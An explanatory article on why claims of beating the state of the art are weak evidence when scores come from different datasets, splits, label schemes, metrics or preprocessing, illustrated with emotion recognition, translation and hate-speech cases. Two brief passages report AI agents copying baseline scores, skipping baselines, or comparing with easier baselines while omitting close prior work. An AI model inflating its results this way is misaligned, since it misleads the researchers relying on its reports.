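# Why comparisons with earlier state-of-the-art results across datasets, languages and modalities are unreliable evidence of improvement

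## What does it mean to say a method beats the state of the art?

In machine learning, the state of the art (SOTA) is the best result reported so far on a task, or the method that produced it. Researchers who propose a new method usually test it on a public dataset and print its score next to those of earlier methods. If the new score is higher, they say that the method beats the state of the art. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 critical surveys of the field, traces this habit to the 1980s, when a public dataset repository and a series of competitions sponsored by US agencies made it popular.

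A shared test lets separate research groups compare their methods, but only if every score in the table comes from that test. Often some scores come from a different test, which may use another dataset or language, or give the system video as well as sound. The difference between an earlier score and the new one then combines the effect of the new method with the effect of changing the test.

### Reading a results table

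*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) proposes EMT-DS, a system that recognises emotions from several kinds of recording at once. The table below is part of one from that paper. Each row is a method, each column a dataset, and each number a percentage accuracy.

| Method | IEMOCAP | DEAP | KEMDy20 | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
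| CAG-MoE | 80.5 | 76.8 | 94.5 | 51.8 |
| TMC | 81.2 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 52.4 |
| QMF | 81.4 | 77.6 | 94.1 | 52.2 |
| EMT-DS (new) | 84.3 | 82.4 | 96.8 | 54.8 |

A dataset is a collection of examples with the right answers attached. IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of English dialogue by ten actors, and DEAP contains recordings of brain waves and other bodily signals from 32 people who watched music videos. KEMDy20 contains conversations among 80 Korean speakers, and CMU-MOSEI contains about 23,000 utterances from videos of people talking alone.

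A split divides a dataset into parts for training the model, choosing its settings (validation) and testing it at the end. On IEMOCAP, Usama and Jung test on one of the five recording sessions, validate on another and train on the rest, rotating until every session has been used for testing. No actor is then in both the training and test data. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model or its designers before the final test, and the score then no longer measures how well the model handles new material.

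The label scheme is the set of categories, their definitions, and the rule for turning people's judgements into one label. For IEMOCAP, the scheme here has four emotions, with "excited" merged into "happy". The DEAP participants rated each video from 1 to 9 for pleasantness and for intensity of feeling, and Usama and Jung split both scales at 5 to get four quadrants. The two columns therefore use different sets of four categories.

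A modality is a kind of input, such as text, audio, video or a medical scan. The IEMOCAP column uses audio and text, and the DEAP column includes no speech. An encoder is the part of a model that turns one modality into numbers the rest of the model can use, and fusion is the way a model combines several modalities. Early fusion joins the features before most of the processing. Late fusion combines the modalities after each has gone through its own encoder, as in EMT-DS.

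The bottom row shows essentially one method (the Korean text needs its own encoder), run by one team, yet its scores are 42 points apart. Differences along a row mostly reflect the tests, whereas reading down a column compares methods on the same test. A reader who compares scores from different papers may be mostly comparing tests without knowing it.

### What the number measures

The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recall a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always choosing the most common class gave 97.68%.

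Precision and recall look at one class only. Take an invented case of 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a tumour. A model flags 30 scans and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 15/30, or 50%. Its recall, the share of the tumours that it finds, is 15/20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.75}{0.50 + 0.75} = 0.60$$

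The model makes 20 mistakes (15 false alarms and 5 missed tumours), so its accuracy is 98%. A model that never flags a tumour also makes 20 mistakes, so it has the same accuracy, but its F1 is zero.

A metric's name doesn't always specify how it is calculated, either. In KEMDy20 about 71% of the utterances are neutral, so a model that always answers "neutral" has an ordinary accuracy of about 71%. Usama and Jung report unweighted accuracy, which gives each of the five emotions equal weight, so the same model would score 20%. F1 also has variants. *Elucidating image-to-set prediction* (Pineda, Salvador and colleagues, 2019) studied systems that list everything present in a photograph. On a dataset of recipe photographs, the same predictions from one model had an F1 of 46.8 with all labels pooled, 43.6 averaged over images and 18.4 averaged over classes, where rare ingredients count as much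 as common ones.

### Copied scores and re-run baselines

The rows above the new method are its baselines, the earlier or simpler methods that it has to beat. Authors can either take a baseline's number from an earlier paper (a copied score) or train and test the old method again under the same conditions as their own (a re-run baseline). Usama and Jung reimplemented every baseline with the same features, splits and tuning budget (50 random trials per dataset) and quoted no numbers from the original papers.

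Copying a published score takes little work, and it may be the only option when a method's code was never released. But the choice of which score to copy can matter even when both papers use the same dataset. Pineda and colleagues collected the published results of 17 methods on MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs. The methods differed in the number of training images, the underlying network, and whether they had a separate validation set. Five of the papers also gave a score for the same plain baseline, an image network called ResNet-101 with a standard training objective, and those scores ranged from 73.7 to 77.1. The five papers reported gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points over their own baselines, so the choice of which baseline score to copy could create or erase a typical gain. One paper's complete method scored 76.3, lower than another paper's plain baseline.

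The use of an outdated baseline may be deliberate. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) notes cases in which researchers used old performance results to claim a larger improvement than a comparison with the current best would have shown. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. If an agent copied the baseline's number or never ran the baseline, the auditor must treat the result as a free "win" for the method and flag it.

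### Three claims that share one phrase

"Our method beats the state of the art" can mean that a system has the highest reported score, that the method caused the higher score, or that the method is better in general. Authors easily move from one of these claims to another, but each needs different evidence.

The claim that a method holds the record is about the literature, so it requires a score on an agreed dataset and metric (a pair Liao and colleagues call a learning problem) and a thorough search for all other results reported on them. Papers can still leave out relevant earlier work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, describes a data-cleaning paper that closely resembles an earlier work, ShapleyPipe, but neither cites it nor compares against it. Many of the agents' papers compare mainly with older or easier baselines.

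Even a sound state-of-the-art result establishes less than most readers assume. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examines the phrase "state of the art", which often appears in over 30% of abstracts at major conferences. Readers may take it to mean that the gain is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most tasks, and that the ranking would survive a small change to the benchmark. A top average score shows none of this. Oh suggests plainer wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark".

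Showing that a method caused an improvement takes a comparison in which only the method differs, repeated often enough to rule out luck. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two imaginary companies to separate the question of which trained classifier is most accurate from the question of which learning algorithm is best. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells needs the most accurate trained classifier it can get. A company that sells a mail program needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will keep learning from what each user marks as junk. One high test score helps answer the first question, but a paper that proposes a method is usually trying to answer the second.

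Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed that a higher score from one trained model is poor evidence that its method is better. They trained one neural network many times to find names in English text, changing only the random numbers, and split the runs into two groups as if each were a different method. They then chose the best of 50 runs from each group, judged on validation data, and compared the two with a standard significance test. The test found a significant difference in 22% of the comparisons, although its false-positive rate should have been at most 5%.

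A higher score may come from luck or from other changes made alongside the proposed method. In metric learning, where a model learns to place similar items close together, researchers added new network layers and training procedures along with the idea they were proposing, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls the resulting effect sizes misleadingly large. Liao and colleagues give a subtler example from reinforcement learning. The algorithm PPO came with better initialisation and rescaled rewards, which its predecessor TRPO lacked. Adding these extras improves the score more than switching algorithms does, and PPO without them does worse than TRPO with them. PPO still does better when both have the extras or neither does, so the algorithm itself helps, but much of the improvement came from the extras.

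The hardest claim to support is the general one, that a method will also do better on new problems. Dietterich calls the question of which algorithm will do better on new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". Liao and colleagues describe what an answer would look like. They call it algorithm transfer, meaning that a method's advantage over a baseline on one learning problem should go along with an advantage on others. Residual networks showed this on a small scale when they beat VGG, an older design, on the large ImageNet collection and the much smaller CIFAR-10.

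Wins reported in separate papers are weaker evidence of improvement than they appear. SMOTE is a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, and researchers have published dozens of variants since 2002. Intharah and colleagues found that, in the papers introducing them, the variants beat SMOTE in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Independent studies find that the gains shrink when the learner is strong and its decision threshold is well tuned. Intharah and colleagues also chose not to combine the published results into one ranking, because each paper used its own protocol.

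### Splitting the gap in two

A little arithmetic shows what goes missing when two scores come from different tests. Write S(M, c) for the score of method M under evaluation conditions c, where "conditions" covers everything besides the method that affects the score: data, split, labels, language, inputs, metric, tuning and test procedure. The new method A has a score under its own conditions, c_A. The old method B has a copied score from conditions c_B. Adding and subtracting the score that B would get under A's conditions gives

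$$S(A,c_A) - S(B,c_B) = \underbrace{[S(A,c_A) - S(B,c_A)]}_{\text{method effect}} + \underbrace{[S(B,c_A) - S(B,c_B)]}_{\text{condition effect}}$$

The left side is the reported gap. On the right, the method effect is the difference between the two methods' scores under the same conditions, and the condition effect is the difference between B's scores under two sets of conditions. Both effects depend on S(B, c_A), B's score under A's conditions, which neither paper reports. Readers know only the sum of the two effects until someone re-runs B under A's conditions.

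Suppose method A scores 82 on dataset X. An earlier paper reported 76 for method B on dataset Y, so A's authors announce a gain of 6 points. Then someone runs B on X and it scores 84. The method effect is 82 − 84 = −2 and the condition effect is 84 − 76 = +8, which add up to the announced 6. A is the worse method on X, and its score is higher than B's earlier result only because X is easier than Y. The comparison can also understate an improvement. If B had scored 70 on X, the method effect would have been +12, and the announced gain would have been half that because X was harder than Y.

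Even ordinary papers place results side by side that readers could mistakenly compare. In its related-work section, *CAMEO* (2025), which presents a collection of emotional speech in several languages, cites an accuracy of 66.01% for a convolutional network on the CREMA-D dataset and, in the same sentence, 82.34% for a pre-trained speech model on an Italian dataset. The paper warns that such results are specific to their language. A hurried reader could still credit the speech model with a 16-point advantage, but comparing the models would require the convolutional network's accuracy on the Italian dataset, which the passage doesn't give.

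Condition effects can be very large. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested published models that recognise emotion from speech, running each under two procedures. For three related networks on EMO-DB, a dataset with ten speakers, the published accuracy averaged 91.9%. A re-run with the usual random split, which puts the same speakers in training and test, gave 92.2%. When training excluded the test speakers and altered copies of the test clips, the average fell to 54.4%. That is a condition effect of about −38 points with the networks unchanged. A new method that scored 70% under the stricter procedure would look 22 points worse than the old networks if compared with their published figure, even though it would be almost 16 points better under equal conditions.

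Re-running B settles the method effect for one set of conditions, and the effect may be different under another. Suppose, in the invented example, that someone also runs A on dataset Y and gets 79:

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 82 | 79 |
| Method B | 84 | 76 |
| Method effect (A − B) | −2 | +3 |

Method A loses on dataset X and wins on dataset Y. Both comparisons are controlled and correct, but each is a poor guide to how the method performs on the other dataset. A general claim therefore requires measuring the method's effect on many datasets, chosen to resemble its intended uses. Liao and colleagues examined 103 benchmarking papers from four leading conferences and found that more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

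## How do the dataset, its split and its preprocessing change a score?

### Hard and easy items

Some test items are much harder than others, so a method can score very differently on two datasets for the same task, or on two samples from one dataset. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, rebuilt a published system that finds blurred areas, folds, air bubbles and pen marks in scanned microscope slides. They tested it on 24 slides, following the original paper's split, and its F1 on single slides ranged from 0.041 to 0.954. Four slides contained 70% of the annotated pixels that counted towards the score, so the overall F1 depended mostly on those four. The 24 slides carried about as much information as six equally weighted ones, and the uncertainty interval around an overall F1 was nearly 0.4 wide.

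An F1 from this benchmark is therefore of little use in another paper's table. Two methods tested on the same slides are much easier to compare, because a hard slide tends to lower both scores. Moutselos and Maglogiannis could detect an improvement from 0.673 to 0.688 when they added one component of the original method, and found a similar gain when they retrained with different random seeds.

Datasets differ in more than difficulty, so changing the dataset often changes how models rank as well as what they score. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, compared two releases of Ru-Jev, a small Russian-language model that chooses among options supplied by the user. On six familiar tasks, each release answered 8,120 of 10,157 questions correctly. On two datasets that neither had trained on, the newer release scored 8.4 points lower at sorting news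 headlines by topic and 5.6 points higher at recognising emotions.

Rankings of established algorithms also depend on the choice of datasets. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) ran 11 algorithms on 187 tabular datasets (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) used in recent papers. Rankings from a handful of datasets were unstable and could contradict each other. When Kohli and colleagues sorted the datasets by age and ranked the algorithms on ten at a time, the top-ranked algorithm changed repeatedly, although CatBoost had a strong average rank.

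### Class balance

F1 also depends on how common the positive class is, and the effect is easy to calculate. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of negative items that a classifier correctly leaves alone. If a fraction π of the test items are positive, the correct flags make up sensitivity × π of all items, and the false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

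$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a classifier has sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90. When half the items are positive, its precision is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. When a tenth are positive, its precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. Recall is 0.80 in both cases, so F1 falls from about 0.84 to about 0.59 even though the classifier has not changed.

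| Share of positive items | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Accuracy moves the other way, because the classifier is better on negative items and the rarer test sets contain more of them.

Now suppose a new classifier has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95, which halves the false alarms. On a test set with 10% positives, its F1 is about 0.71. It looks 13 points worse than a copied score of 0.84 from a balanced test set, even though it is the better classifier. The formula assumes that the positive and negative items are of the same kind in both test sets. A real change of dataset usually alters sensitivity and specificity too, so readers can't simply correct a copied F1 for the new class balance.

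When there are several classes, their balance also affects the score because a model may choose some classes too readily. This tendency caused much of Ru-Jev's fall on the headlines. Of 1,000 headlines, 166 were about politics, but the newer release chose "politics" 318 times and the older one 232 times. If the test set had contained more political headlines, this would have lowered the newer release's score less. Beskorovainyi used half of the headlines to adjust how readily each release chose each topic, then scored both releases on the other half. The newer release's deficit shrank from 8.4 points to 3.4. The same adjustment on the emotion data cut its lead from 5.6 points to 1.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

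### Training data

A results table seldom shows how much training data each method had. Moutselos and Maglogiannis cut 2,185 clean image patches from their 16 training slides, whereas the original paper reported 63,000. The original paper didn't specify the spacing between patches, the magnification, or how much tissue a patch had to contain. Any difference between the original and re-run scores may partly reflect the re-run's training set being 29 times smaller.

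Routine filtering can also have a large effect on scores. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) trained one translation network several times on the same English–German data, changing the maximum sentence length allowed in the training set. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much a translation shares short sequences of words with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. Lowering the limit from 120 word pieces to 60 reduced BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. Translation papers rarely mention this filter, yet most would treat a lead of about one point as evidence of a better system.

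### Leakage

Leakage usually raises a score, and the increase can exceed the difference between any two methods in the table. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) examined two systems for detecting hate speech on Twitter, whose creators had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on a collection of tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Arango and colleagues first reproduced those scores with the published code, then looked for errors in the code.

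Badjatiya and colleagues' system learned word representations from all the labelled tweets, including those later used for testing. When Arango and colleagues trained it on the training tweets alone, its F1, averaged over classes, fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

The second system, by Agrawal and Awekar, had a subtler fault. Hateful tweets were in the minority, so its creators copied them to balance the classes. This is a normal step in training, but they did it before splitting the data. If every hateful tweet appears three times and a random 15% of the data becomes the test set, only about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) of the hateful tweets in the test set will have no copy in the training data. Splitting first and copying afterwards lowered the F1 from 94.5 to 79.6.

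The two errors inflated the systems' scores by 20 and 15 points, which widened the gap between them from 1.4 points to 6.5.

A random split can leak even when the code is correct. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in this collection, and their tweets were in both the training and the test data. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised only those two users would get an F1 of 87%. They then split the data so that no user appeared in both sets, and the two systems scored 43.9 and 34.9.

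Not all of that drop is due to leakage. This test merged the racist and sexist tweets into one class, and with so few prolific authors, a model trained on some of them has few examples of how anyone else writes. Arango and colleagues therefore limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second collection. With training and test authors still separate, the systems scored 78.4 and 75.8. Separating authors lowers a score only slightly when the training data includes enough of them.

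The new mixture contained about half as many tweets as the original collection, but both systems scored higher on a third dataset, from the 2019 SemEval competition, when trained on the mixture. Their F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, respectively. Their F1 for the other tweets fell from over 70 to 50 and 46 because they wrongly labelled many more of these tweets as hateful, so the average over both classes improved by only four and seven points.

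Having the same authors in the training and test sets remains a problem. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites earlier work in which this overlap inflated results on authorship tasks by 5 to 10 points, and notes that mental health researchers still don't consistently prevent it. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess who had written a post from the internal representations of hate-speech models. On Twitter data, training a model to detect hate speech made the authors easier to identify. Topics can cause a similar problem. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate speech in the dataset that Arango and colleagues studied.

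A large language model may also have seen text from a later test during its first round of training (pretraining), which uses huge amounts of text. *APEACH* (2022) compares two Korean models on hate speech. One of them, KcBERT-Large, was pretrained on comments under news articles, and one of the test sets, BEEP!, also consists of news comments. On BEEP!, KcBERT-Large led KoELECTRA by 0.8295 to 0.7916. After the same fine-tuning, it led by only 0.8116 to 0.8101 on sentences that people had written specially for a new test. Overlapping text may explain the larger lead, but KcBERT-Large may also just be good at news comments, which would be a real advantage for moderating them.

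Leakage can also make a new model look worse. When Beskorovainyi first compared the two releases of Ru-Jev, accuracy at judging whether Russian sentences are acceptable appeared to fall from 0.909 to 0.647. The program that prepared the data used one stream of random numbers for all tasks. For the newer release, Beskorovainyi had added label wordings to one task, which used up extra random numbers, so every later task got a different split. As a result, 90.3% of the new validation sentences for the acceptability task had been in the older release's training data. On sentences it hadn't seen, the older release scored 0.650, practically the same as the newer one. The remedy was to give each task its own random numbers, derived from the task's name.

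### Different test sets under one name

Two papers that name the same dataset may have used different items. Machine-translation papers have often reported results on the English–German test set from WMT'14, the 2014 edition of the field's main annual evaluation. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) pointed out that this test set has two versions. During the evaluation, the organisers found problems in some of the data and removed about a tenth of it, leaving 2,737 sentences. They later released a corrected full version with 3,004. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions and never specified which one they had used.

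Using more human reference translations can also raise a score, because a phrase counts as a match if it appears in any of them. On the 2017 English–Finnish test set, Post scored the same system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

Kohli and colleagues found similar confusion in tabular data. Researchers use the name "Higgs" for a dataset with 11 million rows, a much smaller version of it, and a third dataset from an online competition. The credit dataset FICO/HELOC also exists in several variants under one name. Kohli and colleagues recommend citing a unique identifier instead of the name.

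Other datasets shrink over time. The hate-speech dataset that Arango and colleagues used consists of about 16,000 tweet IDs, and each research group has to download the tweets itself. By late 2018 some tweets were gone and Twitter had suspended some users, so Arango and colleagues could recover only 14,949 tweets. If abusive accounts disappear first, the class balance changes too.

The wording of the answer options can change a score even when the texts stay the same. Beskorovainyi had prepared to announce that Ru-Jev had improved at detecting toxic comments, from 0.722 to 0.954. Both releases were tested on the same comments, but the test worded the answer options in five different ways, and the older release had been trained on only one of them. When tested with that wording, the older release scored 0.961.

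Charte, Rivera and colleagues (2018) write in *Tips, guidelines and tools for managing multi-label datasets* that a valid comparison with published results must use the same datasets, split in the same way, and the same validation strategy. To make this practical, they built a public repository of datasets that are already split. Without such a repository, a reader may not be able to tell which split a paper used. For example, the slide paper that Moutselos and Maglogiannis reconstructed gives the number of training slides as 16, 24 and 14 in three different places.

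### Preprocessing

Preprocessing is everything that researchers do to the data between obtaining it and training or scoring a model. Papers often omit the routine steps. For example, a program that looks for flaws in tissue must first separate the tissue on a slide from the empty background, or false alarms on the background will dominate the result. The paper that Moutselos and Maglogiannis reconstructed doesn't explain how it did this, so they used a common technique based on colour and brightness. It discarded 41.4% of the annotated out-of-focus areas but only 2.6% of the air bubbles, because blurring weakens the properties it uses to recognise tissue. Discarded areas can't count as misses, and this step alone shifted the reported sensitivity for one type of flaw by 0.36. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Comparisons between methods on one type of flaw are still fair if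 every method uses the same step, but comparisons between types of flaw aren't.

A preprocessing mistake can reverse a conclusion. In the acceptability task for Ru-Jev, one part of the data had no public labels and carried the code −1, which the preparation program converted to "unacceptable". With these mislabelled sentences included, the newer release scored 0.647, above the 0.599 that a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Without them, its score rose to 0.689, but that baseline rose to 0.737, so the release now scored below it.

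BLEU is the best-documented case. Before counting shared word sequences, a program has to split both texts into words and punctuation marks. This step, called tokenisation, can be done in several ways. "Rich-text", for example, may count as one unit or more. Post processed one system's translations from the 2017 evaluation, and the human references, in several common ways. The same German-to-English translations scored 31.2 with a popular tokeniser and 33.0 with the official scoring script. Across twelve language directions, the choice moved the score by about one point on average. Ignoring capital letters raised the German-to-English score further, to 34.2.

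Post then tried to find out which procedure seven influential papers had used. The procedure was unclear for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. To fix this, Post released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the test set, applies a fixed tokenisation and prints a short code recording the settings, so that readers can compare scores that have the same code.

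### How translation researchers responded

Marie and colleagues read 769 machine-translation papers published between 2010 and 2020 to find out how often papers ignored such differences. Few papers compared their results with copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38.5% claimed that a method was superior even though the compared systems had used different data or preprocessed it differently. Marie and colleagues left out doubtful cases, so they consider this figure a minimum. Some of the claims may still be true, but the papers' evidence can't establish them.

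They also found that 17.4% of the 2019–2020 papers had every fault on their list. These papers relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data.

BLEU remained popular. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) reports that 341 of the 345 papers in a later sample used it. Only 10.4% used COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

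At the annual WMT evaluation, every system translates the same new texts, and human judges determine the official ranking. For the 2025 edition, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues gathered the most recent material they could find, to reduce the risk that systems had trained on it (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For news, speech and social media, they also picked the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate. Professional annotators then marked the errors in each translation.

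The human ranking differed from the automatic one. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but the annotators placed it considerably lower. The organisers had warned of this possibility in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). Some systems produce many candidate translations and use an automatic metric to choose among them, which can give them an advantage when a similar metric scores them. For 2026, WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have humans judge all submissions except obvious outliers. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the resulting data, which covers 48 systems and 102,060 annotated items.

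Human scores also depend on the procedure. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators checked translations under a stricter protocol than WMT's. They caught 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had caught only 21% of the errors the translators marked. A human score copied from one protocol to another is therefore no more reliable than a copied BLEU score. A lower score on a newer WMT test may also mean only that the organisers chose harder texts.

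## How does the choice of labels change a score?

Two papers can report results on different tasks even when they use the same recordings and splits, because the label scheme determines which answers count as correct. The scheme changes whenever researchers add, drop, merge or redefine a category, or use a different rule to settle disagreements between annotators.

### The number of classes

A model that guesses at random among K equally likely classes is right 1/K of the time, which is 25% for four classes and 14.3% for seven. Baah-Mensah and Owusu re-ran a recurrent network on EMO-DB with the test speakers kept out of training. It scored 81.3% with four emotions and 60.0% with all seven. A second network fell from 77.4% to 53.4%.

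Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for lucky guesses. It compares the accuracy, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if the model gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k t_k\, a_k$$

Here t_k is the share of items that belong to class k, and a_k is the share of the model's answers that name class k. Kappa is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

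If the recurrent network gave each answer equally often, p_e would be 1/K. Its kappa would then be (0.813 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.75 with four emotions and (0.600 − 0.143) / 0.857 = 0.53 with seven. This gap is as wide as the gap in accuracy, so guessing can't fully explain it. The full set adds boredom, disgust and fear, and some of these are probably hard to tell from the other emotions. Kappa doesn't correct for that, so kappas from four-class and seven-class tests are still not comparable.

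When the classes are unequal in size, 1/K is too low a baseline for accuracy. *Learning Discriminative Features using Center Loss and Reconstruction as Regularizer* (Tripathi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2019) used only the improvised dialogues in IEMOCAP, where 48.8% of the items are neutral. Always answering "neutral" would give 48.8% accuracy but a kappa of zero.

Usama and Jung report unweighted accuracy, which is the average of the per-class recalls. Papers on emotional speech usually call ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy", and the choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues list one earlier system with 62.8% accuracy and 63.9% average recall, and another with 68.8% accuracy and 59.4% average recall, so either could be reported as the state of the art.

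### Merging and dropping classes

Suppose a hypothetical test has 1,000 items, with 200 each labelled angry, sad, neutral, happy and excited. A model gets 300 wrong, and 100 of those mistakes are confusions between happy and excited. If the researchers merge these two labels into one class, those 100 answers count as correct, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80% without any change in the model's predictions.

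The other measures rise too. Suppose the model gets 60 items wrong in each class and gives each of the five answers equally often:

| | Five classes | Happy and excited merged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Average recall | 70% | 76% |
| Chance agreement p_e | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Kappa allows for the higher chance agreement but still goes up, because the merge removed the distinction that the model found hardest.

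In practice, papers that don't merge happy and excited often leave one of them out altogether, which changes the items as well as the categories. Padi, Sriram and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Speech Emotion Recognition using Transfer Learning and Spectrogram Augmentation*, trained and tested one system on IEMOCAP under all three schemes, always with angry, sad and neutral as the other classes:

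| Fourth class | Items | Share neutral | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy only | 4,490 | 38.0% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| Excited only | 4,936 | 34.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Happy and excited merged | 5,531 | 30.9% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

The happy-only scheme gives the highest accuracy and the lowest average recall. It has only 595 happy items, so mistakes on them barely affect accuracy, but recall on them makes up a quarter of the average. The merged scheme has the lowest accuracy but beats always answering "neutral" by the widest margin (about 33 points, against 28 for happy only). Padi and colleagues compared their system only with earlier ones tested under the same scheme. If one paper reported the happy-only accuracy and another reported the merged accuracy, a reader would see a 2.4-point difference even though the system was the same.

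### The IEMOCAP case

Researchers share the IEMOCAP dataset but have never settled how to use it. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed recent papers that had tested on it. The dataset has no official test set. Each of its five sessions records a different man and woman, partly improvising and partly reading from scripts, and three annotators judged each segment. Most papers use the same four classes as Usama and Jung, which leaves 5,531 of the 10,039 utterances.

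Researchers divide the utterances in two main ways. A speaker-dependent test splits them at random, so the same ten speakers appear in both training and testing. A speaker-independent test holds out one session (five folds) or one speaker (ten folds) at a time. A few papers have tested only on the fifth session.

Some systems have been tested both on speakers who also appear in the training data and on unseen speakers. In *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021) adapted HuBERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled speech. Their best version had an accuracy of 79.58% with shared speakers and 73.01% with unseen ones. Antoniou and colleagues list three more pairs of scores: 77.47% and 70.99%, 81.0% and 74.2%, and 75.5% and 68.63%. The difference is between 6.5 and 6.9 points in all four pairs. Across the 14 models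 that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, it ranged from 4.8 to 9.4 points. Their best model reportedly beat the previous state of the art by less than the difference between its own two scores, with leads of 3.40 points for shared speakers and 1.26 for unseen ones.

Even the 3.40 is doubtful, because it depends on a copied score of 76.18% for a system called Head Fusion. Antoniou and colleagues report 76.18% for what appears to be the same system on improvised speech alone, and 67.28% on improvised and scripted speech together. If it is the same system, Wang and colleagues compared their own score on all the speech with a Head Fusion score on only the improvised speech, which is easier, and so understated their lead.

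Improvised speech seems easier to classify than scripted speech. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with Global-Aware Fusion on Multi-scale Feature Representation*, Zhu and Li (2022) proposed GLAM, a network that reached 81.18% on improvised speech, 71.44% on scripted speech and 73.70% on both. The large share of neutral items in the improvised part can't fully explain the gap, because GLAM's average recall was also about nine points higher there. Some researchers leave out the scripted speech because, as Tripathi and colleagues explain, its lines correlate strongly with the emotion labels, so a model might learn the words instead of the tone of voice. This is sensible for some studies, but it makes their scores look better than those of papers that use all the speech.

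Antoniou and colleagues recommend that every paper first report results on one common test, then on any variations. The common test uses four classes, with happy and excited merged, all 5,531 items, and ten folds, each with one speaker for testing, one for validation and eight for training. They ran the published code of six systems under these rules. GLAM scored 63.82%, about 10 points below its published 73.70% for all the speech and 17 below its published figure for improvised speech. The 73.70% would have put it second among the six, but it came last under the common test.

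The drop of 10 points has several possible causes:

- The test speakers were now absent from the training data.
- The happy items were back. Zhu and Li write that they labelled excited speech as happy, but according to Antoniou and colleagues their procedure dropped the items originally labelled happy.
- The new test had a validation set. Zhu and Li had used 100 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data, with nothing set aside for validation.

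Antoniou and colleagues nearly reproduced the published results when they retrained GLAM under its original rules, so a fault in the code is unlikely. They attribute the drop to the happy items, but the test that produced the 63.82% also changed the speakers.

Other results give a rough idea of the size of each effect. Zhu and Li report in an appendix that GLAM's accuracy fell by 2.1 points when they added a validation set. Adding the happy items to the excited ones lowered the score of Padi and colleagues' system by 2.0 points, and testing on unseen speakers lowered the scores of the four systems above by about 6.5. These add up to a little more than the actual drop, but the sum is a guess because only the first figure was measured on GLAM, and nobody has checked it by changing the conditions one at a time.

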